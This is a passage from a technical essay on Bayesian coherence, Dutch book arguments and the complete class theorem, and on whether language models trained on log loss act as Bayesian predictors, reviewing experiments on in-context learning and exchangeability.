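| Ticket | Price |
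|---|---|
| Pays 1 if the first two items are both 1 | 1/3 |
| Pays 2/3 if the first item is 0 | 1/3 |
| Pays 1/3 if the first item is 1 | 1/6 |

She pays 5/6 in all. If the first item is 0, she gets back 2/3 and loses 1/6. If it is 1, she gets 1/3 from the last ticket, and the bookmaker pays her another 1/3 for a new ticket that pays 1 if the second item is 1. She receives from the first ticket whatever she owes on the new one, so she has taken in 2/3 and again loses 1/6.

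This can't happen to someone who conditionalises. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) explains that we can translate each of her later bets into a conditional bet at the earlier time, so the converse theorem for bets at one time applies.

The bookmaker's method depends on knowing the forecaster's plan in advance, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out. Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, proves that for any series of outcomes, and any series of forecasts that give every possible future a positive probability, some larger distribution yields those forecasts by conditioning on the outcomes together with other information. A weather forecaster, for example, learns each morning whether it rained, but also receives data from stations around the world. So if she hasn't announced a plan, nobody can bet against her with a chance of gain and no risk of loss. Vovk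 proposes a stronger test, in which a sceptic starts with limited capital and bets against the forecasts. If the capital grows a great deal, that counts against the forecaster, although the sceptic could have lost.

Another premise is that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. Suppose someone gives probability 1/3 to each of a, b and c, and knows she will learn either "a or b" or "b or c". Conditioning raises b to 1/2 in both cases, so a bookmaker can buy a ticket on b from her today for 1/3 and sell it back tomorrow for 1/2. She loses 1/6 because she conditionalises. Gallow uses such cases to argue that Dutch book arguments for conditionalisation are invalid. One can reply that she should condition on having been told "a or b", which excludes having been told "b or c". A sequence predictor avoids the problem because exactly one item comes next.

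### The complete class theorem

Wald's theorem applies without a bookmaker. Suppose the data come from one of finitely many possible sources. A decision rule chooses an action for each set of data, and its risk under a source is its expected loss when that source generates the data. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low under every source and lower under at least one.

The theorem assumes that rules may randomise and that the set of achievable risks is closed and bounded below. Every admissible rule is then a Bayes rule, meaning it minimises the average risk under some prior over the sources. The proof treats each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks under each source. Randomising between rules fills in the lines between points, so the set is convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower edge, where a flat surface can touch the set without cutting into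 it, and the slope of that surface gives the prior. If there are infinitely many sources, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules may be only limits of Bayes rules.

For a predictor, the action is a set of probabilities and the loss can be log loss. Let the possible sources be coin A, which lands 1 with probability 1/4, and coin B, which does so with probability 3/4. Over two tosses, the expected losses in bits are these:

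| Predictor | If the source is A | If the source is B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of A and B | 1.954 | 1.954 |
| Laplace's rule | 1.960 | 1.960 |
| Reversed rule | 2.210 | 2.210 |
| Always 1/4 | 1.623 | 3.208 |

The mixture does better than Laplace's rule and the reversed rule whichever coin is the source, so neither rule is admissible. The predictor that always predicts 1/4 is admissible, because no predictor does better if the source is A, but it never learns.

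These verdicts depend on which sources are considered possible. No predictor has a lower expected log loss on data from a measure P than P itself, so the reversed rule is admissible if it is one of the possible sources. If every sequence measure is a possible source, then every predictor is admissible and the theorem excludes none of them. Like Ryabko's theorems about mixtures, it is informative only relative to a set of hypotheses.

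### From losses to optimised agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky used results of this kind to predict that sufficient optimization would make AI agents appear coherent. In the version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay 50 dollars for a taxi to a city it prefers. After three rides it is back where it started and has spent 150 dollars. The programmers might notice the waste, a learning algorithm might reinforce cheaper behaviour, or the agent might correct itself, and none of this requires knowing a coherence theorem.

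On this view, strong and general optimisation will remove behaviour that is clearly worse than an alternative that takes little computation to find. Incoherence corresponds to such behaviour, so we shouldn't expect to be able to predict any large, specific incoherence in a highly optimised agent. This is weaker than saying that the agent will be coherent, because full coherence would take too much computation. For example, suppose lemma B helps to prove theorem A. An agent asked about A alone may give it a lower probability than it later gives to "A and B", because the second question suggests a proof.

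Arbital also acknowledges that some optimisation pressure might be strong enough to produce an advanced agent without removing a particular form of incoherence. Whether this applies to a trained predictor depends on which of its probabilities training could penalise.

### Why next-item probabilities are safe

Suppose a bookmaker can trade with a predictor only at its current next-item probabilities, but can choose his stakes based on everything that has happened so far. Given that history, each bet has an expected net payoff of zero under the predictor's P, so the total over any fixed number of items also has an expected value of zero. The predictor therefore can't lose on every sequence.

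The reversed rule is as safe from a sure loss as Laplace's. The forecaster who switched rules lost money because she had quoted a price of 1/3 for "1, then 1" in advance. Her next-item probabilities alone, 1/2 and then 1/3, imply a price of 1/6 for that ticket, and at that price the bookmaker has no sure gain. Predictors that give some item probability zero are a small exception, because they would sell tickets on that item for nothing and so risk a loss with no chance of a gain. A softmax output never gives an item probability zero, so coherence excludes no predictor with a softmax output.

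A system that answers other questions as well can fail. Suppose a language model gives the first item probability 0.5 of being 1, and gives the second item probability 2/3 of being 1 after a 1 and 1/3 after a 0. Its implied probability that the second item is 1 is

0.5 · 2/3 + 0.5 · 1/3 = 0.5.

Asked directly for the probability that the second item is 1, however, it answers 0.6. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, give the trades that exploit such a difference, following Teller and Lewis:

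- Before the first item, the bookmaker sells the model a ticket that pays 1 if the second item is 1, for 0.60.
- At the same time, he buys from the model a contract that will pay 2/3 if the first item is 1 and 1/3 if it is 0. At the model's own first-item probability, this is worth 0.50.
- After the first item, he buys from the model a ticket that pays 1 if the second item is 1, at its next-item probability of 2/3 or 1/3.

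The model's net result from each trade depends on what happens, but the total doesn't:

| First two items | Ticket bought for 0.60 | Contract sold for 0.50 | Ticket sold after the first item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +0.400 | −0.167 | −0.333 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −0.600 | −0.167 | +0.667 | −0.10 |
| 01 | +0.400 | +0.167 | −0.667 | −0.10 |
| 00 | −0.600 | +0.167 | +0.333 | −0.10 |

If the direct answer had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade. Reason and colleagues also calculate the most he can extract if the model must always have enough money to cover what it might owe. For a difference of 0.1, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 9% of the model's wealth.

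We can't tell from the loss which answer is wrong. If the first item is really 1 with probability 0.8 and the two later probabilities are right, the direct answer of 0.6 is correct and the first next-item probability is wrong. The model could also give coherent answers that are all wrong.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite for claims like Yudkowsky's. He found that none of them establishes what these writers often say, that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Dominated strategies don't appear in the representation theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but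 they constrain only probabilities. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent can already rank its options.

Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, according to which an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, but she may not. She could be exploited if she traded the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, and this policy never requires her to act against a preference.

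Defenders of the coherence argument have replied that an agent with such gaps misses gains. The agent can be modelled as a committee of two members, each with their own utilities, who accept a trade only if neither objects. Suppose they hold something worth 1 to each of them. A coin toss will decide whether they can swap it for something worth 4 to the first member and 0 to the second, or the reverse. If the member who would lose vetoes the swap, each gets 1. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever swap comes up, each has an expected utility of 2. A committee that makes every such agreement acts as if it were maximising a single utility function, which in this example is the sum of the members' utilities. The reply is persuasive for agents that can foresee their options and commit to choices in advance. But it assumes that each member already maximises expected utility, so it doesn't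 supply the missing theorem.

Thornley's objection matters more for agents than for predictors, because predictors have no preferences. Thornley also doesn't dispute the theorems that connect incoherent probabilities with sure losses. If training assigns every output a numerical loss, that loss ranks all the outputs, so the complete class theorem can apply to the loss even if the trained system lacks complete preferences.

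### Whether the ideal fits real systems

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questions whether we can learn much about real reasoners from the Bayesian ideal. His *Against strong bayesianism* uses the example of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which is a giant lookup table. If the table held the best action for every input over the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly, but nobody could learn how to reason by studying it. Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian, which has to simulate every possible universe, is likewise a different kind of thing from a system that reasons with limited resources.

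In a dialogue in the essay, a character tries to follow the Bayesian ideal literally. Since ideal Bayesians don't update on old evidence, she wonders whether she should ignore it too. She also asks whether to consider every sceptical hypothesis, such as a deceiving demon. Her Bayesian friend keeps telling her to use common sense, which the ideal doesn't provide.

A commenter replied with a comparison to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. A good engine designer knows the equations of thermodynamics, even though writing them on a car's engine won't improve it. The comparison works better for log loss than for coherence. Engineers can measure any engine against Carnot's limit, and regret can be used similarly to measure predictors. Coherence can't be used this way because next-item probabilities are already coherent before training starts. The universal representation's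 prior over fixed sequences is also close to Blockhead, since it amounts to a table with the probability of every text.

In a later essay, *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo objects to assigning probabilities to statements as if each were simply true or false. For example, "There is a shop 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but strictly false. A commenter answered that such a statement has several interpretations, and that a Bayesian can be uncertain about which one the speaker intended. The objection doesn't affect next-token probabilities, since the next token is always one specific token. But it does make incoherence in verbal answers harder to diagnose, because two answers that seem to conflict may rest on different readings of the question.

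### Changing one's mind without conditioning

Conditionalisation assumes that one has learned something for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted to allow for experience that only shifts probabilities. Suppose someone who uses Laplace's rule glimpses the first item in poor light, and her probability that it is a 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.7. By Jeffrey's rule, she keeps her conditional probabilities and reweights them, so her probability for a 1 in second place becomes

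0.7 · 2/3 + 0.3 · 1/3 = 0.57.

The AI researcher Abram Demski defends a more permissive view called radical probabilism. As *Why I'm not a Bayesian* summarises it, an agent's probabilities must be coherent at each moment, but the agent may move to any other coherent set at any time. One reason for this view is that thinking longer can reveal new consequences of existing beliefs. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk mentions a similar reason, which goes back to Ian Hacking in 1967, that Bayesian conditioning ignores the effort that thinking takes.

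Each probability must still eventually settle down. If one kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a bookmaker could repeatedly buy a ticket at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, making 0.2 each time. His profits would grow without limit, though he would never have more than 0.4 at risk on the ticket he held.

The Lewis–Teller argument doesn't refute this view, because it applies only to agents with a fixed plan to depart from conditioning. A defender of conditionalisation could say that every change of mind is conditioning on something, such as a new thought. By Vovk's result, an unannounced series of forecasts can always be interpreted this way. But conditionalisation is then compatible with any series of forecasts, which is close to the deflationary view.

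Both descriptions can fit the same language model. Suppose a model works through a mathematical problem in writing, and its stated probability that a conjecture is true rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If we treat that probability as the model's opinion about the conjecture, the opinion has changed without outside evidence, which radical probabilism permits. But the written reasoning is now part of the model's context, and its next-token probabilities are exactly what conditioning P on that context gives.

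### What could play the bookmaker's part

Training on next-item log loss checks only the model's next-item probabilities, which were never at risk of being incoherent. If a text contains the estimate "60%", the model lowers its loss by predicting that the writer will put "60%". The loss does not compare that figure with the probabilities the model itself would give to the events in question. Training might still make the two agree by making both accurate, but it has no separate penalty for a mismatch. Training therefore seems to exert the kind of pressure that Arbital's loophole describes.

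The situation changes if training scores the model's direct answers against what happens. De Finetti later replaced the bookmaker with a quadratic penalty, the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In the example above, the model's penalties for the first item, the second item given the first, and the direct answer total between 0.52 and 1.05, depending on the sequence. The total falls by 0.004, whichever sequence occurs, if the direct answer drops from 0.60 to 0.57, the first-item probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51, and both second-item probabilities rise by 0.03. These changes mirror the bookmaker's trades by lowering the price of the ticket the model overpaid for and raising the prices of the tickets it sold too cheaply.

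So a scoring rule can push a predictor toward coherence, as the bookmaker does, but the push is small compared with the total penalty, and it exists only if training scores all of these answers. Developers could also penalise disagreement between the answers directly, but a model could then avoid that penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, which is coherent but useless.

Incoherence can also hurt a system that acts on an expectation about its own later predictions. Reason and colleagues studied models that choose which data to collect next by estimating how much each observation would reduce their uncertainty. For a coherent model, several standard formulas give the same estimate. For an approximate version of Bayesian linear regression, they gave different estimates, and one common formula led the model to collect worse data than random choice. Another formula, which used the average of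 the model's expected later predictions, brought the model within 0.008 nats of exact Bayesian inference (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

In a test of eight other approximate models, the two formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. The loss per disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was not correlated with its incoherence. Two models with about the same incoherence lost 0.030 and 0.0035 nats per disagreement, so a training process that rewarded only results would put much more pressure on the first than on the second.

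A market in which a system has to trade at its stated probabilities would be the closest thing to a real bookmaker. The model in the example would lose 0.10 per ticket there until something changed. It could stop the loss without becoming coherent or settling which probability is right, by offering to buy the second-item ticket for no more than 0.50 and to sell it for no less than 0.60.

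## The view that training on log loss produces Bayesian prediction

Every predictor's next-item probabilities are coherent, but training on log loss favours some predictors over others. On one view, the predictor it favours most is Bayesian in a stronger sense than the universal representation provides, because its prior comes from the training data.

Suppose a program generates each training sequence in two steps. It picks a task θ with probability π(θ), for example a coin with a certain bias, and then draws a sequence x of n items from that task's measure P_θ. It keeps no record of the task. The sequences then follow the mixture P of these measures with π as the prior, and a predictor with measure Q has an expected total log loss of

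−Σₓ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x) + Σₓ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the training distribution, which is the same for every predictor. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is never negative and is zero only if Q = P. So the mixture has the lowest expected loss, and its conditional probabilities are posterior predictives with π as the prior. In the earlier example with coins A and B (biases 1/4 and 3/4), the divergence over two tosses is 0.006 bits for Laplace's rule, which is how much worse it did than the equal mixture, and 0.046 bits for a predictor that always gives 1/2.

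Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, used this argument to explain meta-learning, in which a network trained on many tasks learns to pick up new ones quickly. The training algorithm doesn't use Bayes' rule, but the samples already reflect it. In 16,000 training sequences, half from each coin, about 2,000 sequences from coin A and 6,000 from coin B begin with a 1. A second 1 follows in about 500 of those from A and 4,500 of those from B, or 5,000 of the 8,000. A network that learns how often a second 1 follows a first therefore predicts a second 1 with probability 5/8, which is the posterior predictive probability. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) credits Ortega and colleagues with the theory and stresses that the network needs no task labels.

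### A prior named in advance

The universal representation guarantees that a trained network has some prior, while the argument from log loss implies a specific prior, so its predictions could turn out to be false. For example, a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases should follow Laplace's rule, so after ten ones it should give another 1 a probability of 11/12. After the same ten ones, a network trained on coins A and B should give another 1 a probability of almost exactly 3/4.

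Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran a test of this kind with two small transformers. They trained the first on sequences from coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 in equal numbers, and the second on sequences from coins with uniformly distributed biases. On new sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between two exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors was 2.290 bits. Both differences had a standard error of 0.015 bits.

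Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made an earlier and broader comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one item to the next, on ten prediction tasks with sequences of 20 items. Three of the tasks involved coins and differed only in how the biases were distributed. The exact posterior predictive probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, 1/2 and 1/6 in these tasks, and after a single 1 it rises to 2/3, 3/4 and 2/7. The researchers trained ten networks for each task and measured the divergence between the networks' predictions and the exact ones on 500 sequences. The two were virtually indistinguishable. The runs differed early in training but converged on the same predictions. In four further tasks, the networks chose between two gambling machines and were trained on reward instead of log loss. They earned about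 as much as the best possible Bayesian player.

The regret bound for mixtures applies here too, with a task's share of the training sequences as its prior weight. For a task that supplied one sequence in a million, an ideally trained network's regret is at most 20 bits. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that the error of in-context learning has a bound of the same form, log(N)/τ, when the source is a mixture of N transformers and the context has length τ. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the right task at a rate that depends on the distribution of training tasks.

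### Documents as tasks

Ordinary text doesn't come from a program that picks tasks. To apply the idea to language models, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each document has a hidden concept, such as the format of an encyclopedia biography. The concept determines a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends on an unobserved state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities. A language model has to infer the concept from a document's earlier sentences to predict the later ones. According to the survey, this paper was the first to interpret in-context learning in Bayesian terms.

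A prompt can exploit this ability. Biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the examples are evidence for that concept, and "Polish" becomes the most probable continuation.

Prompts, however, don't look like training documents. In a biography, for example, a new person's name rarely follows "German". Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly, and prove that inference still succeeds if each example contains enough evidence to outweigh the unnatural breaks between examples. Suppose an example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 bits on average, and each break can take away at most 2. Ten examples then typically leave odds of at least 1,000 to 1 for the right concept. The theorem shows that the model's most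 probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's probabilities are right.

They also built an artificial dataset with five concepts and 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens. Networks trained on it answered more accurately when prompts contained more or longer examples. In-context learning failed if the training data had only one concept, or if the transitions between tokens were random. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, which is consistent with the Bayesian account because those concepts had no prior weight.

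Another of their results is harder to fit in. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the networks compared as follows:

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-layer transformer | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| 12-layer transformer | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| 16-layer transformer | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers but was much more accurate. Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points with the order of the examples. A network's loss on documents therefore does not determine how it will respond to prompts.

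### Rare histories and longer sequences

The divergence in the derivation weights every sequence by its probability under P, so errors on rare sequences add little to the loss. Feder and Urbanke give a version for single predictions. At each position, a model's expected excess loss over the posterior predictive equals the average divergence between the two predictions, with histories weighted by how often they occur in training. If the excess is 0.001 bits, the divergence after a history that comes up once in a million sequences could still be as large as 1,000 bits. The model's prediction after a history that never comes up has no effect on the loss. Few-shot prompts are improbable even under the model that Xie and colleagues propose for documents, so a model with low training loss can still make large errors on them.

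Ortega and colleagues warn in particular about sequences longer than those in training. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested this with binary sources in which the next item depends on a varying number of previous ones. Context Tree Weighting is the exact Bayesian predictor for these sources. They trained networks on 64 million sequences of 256 items. On new sequences of that length, the largest transformer matched the exact predictor and the largest LSTM came close, so the two made almost the same predictions. Their predictions diverged on sequences of 1,024 items, where the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed.

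A network's predictions may still resemble Bayesian updating at sequence lengths outside its training distribution. *Universal priors* (2026) studies transformers that estimate many unknown quantities together. Under the training distribution, their estimates were close to those of the exact Bayesian method. At other lengths, they were close to the result of raising the likelihood to some power α before applying Bayes' rule, which makes each observation count for more or less than it should. For example, with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and α = 1/2, the predicted probability of a one after eight ones would be 5/6 instead of 9/10.

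### Where the tasks come from

The derivation holds for any training distribution P, so it doesn't depend on how the analyst divides P into tasks. The optimum is P's conditional probability. Laplace's rule gives the correct predictions for both Pólya's urn and coins with uniformly distributed biases, so a network trained on either should learn it. The data and the loss don't determine whether the network is estimating a coin's bias or keeping track of an urn. Training on Friedman's urn would likewise produce the reversed rule.

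Ortega and colleagues argue that even a single stream of data can be divided into training sequences, each with its own task. Suppose a network with finitely many memory states reads an endless stream from one deterministic source. At least one memory state must recur infinitely often. We can treat each stretch of the stream between two visits to that state as a separate training sequence, and treat the source's condition at the start of the stretch as the task. They conclude that meta-learning can arise without anyone planning it, and that it is then hard to control what the network learns.

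This brings the view close to the deflationary one, except that someone who knows P can write the prior down before seeing the network's predictions. For a language model, however, it isn't clear what P is. The training set is a finite sample, and Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the average log loss on a sample is lowest when the predictions match the sample's own frequencies. The corresponding prior puts equal weight on each training text and none on anything else. A model with that prior would reproduce its training texts, and would use Bayes' rule only to work out which one it had been given. A useful model has to generalise, so it can't fully minimise its loss on the sample, and the argument from log loss doesn't determine how it will generalise.

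### Two priors for the same training data

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this ambiguity in a case where they could calculate both priors. Each task is a list of eight numbers that determines a noisy linear relation between inputs and a target. They drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on examples from those tasks. They used squared error, for which the optimal prediction is the posterior mean of the target.

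One candidate prior gives equal weight to each of the M training tasks. The other is the normal distribution from which the tasks were drawn, and its posterior mean is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The two priors can lead to very different predictions on a new task. In a simpler case with one coefficient, suppose the training tasks have slopes of 0 and 2, and the new task has a slope of 0.8. After five examples with input 1 and target 0.8, at the experiment's noise level, slope 0 is about 3,000 times as probable as slope 2 under the prior over training tasks, so the predicted target is near 0, while ridge regression gives 0.76.

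With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer predicted like a Bayesian whose prior covered only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. It then did much better on new tasks than a Bayesian with the training-task prior would have, and slightly worse on the training tasks.

The researchers also varied the amount of training while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Up to 16,384 tasks, more training brought the transformer's predictions closer to those made with the prior over the training tasks. From 32,768 tasks on, more training brought them closer to ridge regression. This is hard to explain if training approaches the minimum of the training loss, because predicting with the prior over the training tasks always achieves that minimum. With 32,768 tasks, the network saw each one in roughly 3,900 sequences,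 so it had ample opportunity to learn them. Capacity may be part of the explanation, because predicting with that prior requires the network to store about 262,000 numbers that ridge regression doesn't need. Consistent with this, the threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with a stronger penalty on large weights.

The "non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian with respect to the prior over the M training tasks. Ridge regression is as Bayesian as the alternative, and the network that used it had arguably found the better prior. Aswadi and colleagues more neutrally describe a shift from a memorising scheme to a generalising one. The result still counts against a simple version of the view, on which one can infer a network's prior from its training tasks alone.

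### How close training comes to the optimum

A network can reach the optimum only if some setting of its weights represents it and the training algorithm finds that setting. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training reaches the minimum. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proves the same result for prompts made of input-output pairs. It adds that the proof applies to any architecture, so the proof can't show that a particular one can represent or learn the optimum. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTMs with networks that received only the last few items, the predictions became much worse.

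For some problems, we know that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) constructs transformers that approximate the posterior predictive for Gaussian process regression, a method for fitting smooth curves. The layers carry out a form of gradient descent towards the posterior mean and variance, and adding layers reduces the error. The construction shows that a transformer can represent such a solution, but not that training will find it.

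In other cases nobody can calculate the optimum. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs, to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols, so the training distribution was computable. Every network's loss was below a bound calculated from the lengths of the programs. But the researchers describe the bound as rather loose, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the optimum.

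Feder and Urbanke measured the remaining distance on a harder problem with a known optimum. Each token stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. The table that matches 16 tokens to 16 pairs changes with every sequence, so a predictor has to work it out from the tokens. The exact Bayesian predictor averages over about 259 million possible tables. After 1,024 tokens, the regrets against a predictor that knows the source were these:

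| Predictor | Regret on the next token (bits) |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian predictor | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |

The eight-layer networks also had more training, so the improvement isn't due to depth alone. The two-layer networks predicted more like a Bayesian with simpler hypotheses than like the optimal predictor. As in the regression experiment, a network that does not match one Bayesian predictor may resemble another.

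### Predictions outside the training conditions

Low training loss guarantees little about a network's predictions on unusual sequences, so agreement with the Bayesian predictor on such sequences is stronger evidence that the network has acquired a particular prior. Feder and Urbanke therefore calculated what the exact Bayesian predictor would do in several new situations, and then tested transformers with fixed weights.

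In one test, the networks had trained on sequences in which each of 64 tokens stood for a fixed pair of values, and the two values again followed separate chains. The researchers then shuffled the tokens' labels. A Bayesian predictor that is certain the two values evolve separately can't learn the connections that the shuffling creates, so its regret should level off above zero. For one group of sources, the researchers calculated that level as 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309, so the transformer closely matched the exact predictor even when that predictor's assumption was wrong.

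In another test, the source changed after 256 tokens. Replacing both chains should cause twice as much extra loss as replacing one, so the predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. This is weaker evidence for a specific prior, because any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

Two further tests examined particular predictions on sources like those in training. The first looked at tokens appearing for the first time, when nothing in the sequence shows directly what tends to follow them. If the training sources had a common preference for certain tokens, the transformers used what had followed other tokens, and came within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor. If the sources had no such preference, the transformers predicted almost uniformly, as they should. The second test measured how much prediction improves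 when the order of the tokens is known, since a predictor needs the order to copy what followed a token last time. For one type of source, knowing the order reduced the exact predictor's loss by 0.262 bits after 64 tokens. The corresponding difference between a transformer trained on ordered sequences and one trained on shuffled sequences was 0.263 bits.

These networks had at most 26 million parameters and 64 different tokens. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that matching losses don't establish that a network computes a posterior internally. Their method also requires a training distribution that someone can write down, with new parameters for each sequence. They expect the correspondence to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because the network then has no exact predictor to match. Web text may well be such data, since documents copy one another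 and the mix of subjects changes over time.

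## Do language models treat reordered data as a Bayesian would?

If the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one source, their order carries no information. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all describe the examples this way makes the same predictions whatever their order. If training on log loss produces Bayesian prediction, a language model's predictions should also depend little on the order, at least when the prompt makes clear that it is irrelevant.

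*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives a practical example of why order matters. A drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to predict the rest one by one, so that it can decide whether to stop early. If the model's prediction for a patient depends on whether that patient comes first or last, the company's decision depends partly on an arbitrary ordering.

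### Tests on a model's own continuations

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property, which every exchangeable predictor has. They gave a model n observed items and let it generate m more, adding each generated item to the prompt before the next. They repeated this up to 200 times per setting and calculated three statistics:

- T₁ is the average of the first half of the generated items minus the average of the second half.
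- T₂ is the average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) · zᵢ, where zᵢ is a generated item. It compares an item's association with its immediate successor and with an item k places later.
- T₃ is the spread, across the repetitions, of the parameter estimated from the generated items (for coins, the share of ones).

T₁ and T₂ have an expected value of zero under the martingale property. The reversed rule fails on T₁. After a single 1, its probabilities of a 1 in the next two places are 1/3 and 5/12, so the expected T₁ is −1/12 when m = 2. T₃ should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the observed data grow. Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure with an exact Bayesian predictor, which for coins was Laplace's rule, to see how much chance variation to expect.

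The models were Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Each prompt stated that the data were independent and identically distributed. The main results for T₁ and T₂ were these:

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 |
| Coin flips, same biases | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
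| Normal draws, mean −1, variance 1 | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviate |

In the patient records, a diagnosis had probability 0.7 with fever and 0.3 without. The paper's appendix gives 100 observed and 50 generated records for this experiment. GPT-3.5 passed the two checks on normal draws, but the variance of its generated numbers was 0.71, which is too low. The noise alone has variance 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only add to it.

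T₃ shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and at closer to that rate for Mistral and the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the small GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of flips from coins with random biases. This moved its behaviour towards the martingale property, as expected from the log loss argument, but it still didn't pass every check.

Some of the failures on long continuations may come from rare lapses. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, at least one lapse will occur in 22% of 25-item continuations and 63% of 100-item continuations. Falck and colleagues make this point, so they kept most continuations short and discarded outliers. When they had Llama 2 and Mistral generate ten times as many flips as the models had been given, the proportion of ones rose steadily.

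### Which hypothesis the tests refute

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but they tested only the narrower hypothesis that the models carry out Bayesian inference with an exchangeable model. Their tests of that hypothesis are strong. They use data from the model's own measure P, so a mismatch between P and the real source can't explain a failure. They also apply to sequences of limited length, because the remaining items of a finite exchangeable sequence all have the same distribution given the earlier ones. If the true average of T₁ is not zero, no prior over coins reproduces the model's predictions.

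The tests cannot refute the universal representation, because a model that drifts towards ones is still conditioning its own P on its own output. Its P gives ones a higher probability at later positions.

These results also don't rule out a Bayesian with hypotheses about order. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the account by Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers a document's hidden concept, doesn't assume exchangeable examples. Flips described in the text as independent may also not be. People who make up coin flips produce sequences that aren't independent, and a good predictor of text should give some weight to the possibility that the flips were made up.

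Passing the tests would not establish exchangeability either. Exponential smoothing, for example, has the martingale property even though it gives recent items more weight. Falck and colleagues also reshuffled the observed items for each continuation, so their results average over the order of the examples in the prompt.

### Models that favour recent flips

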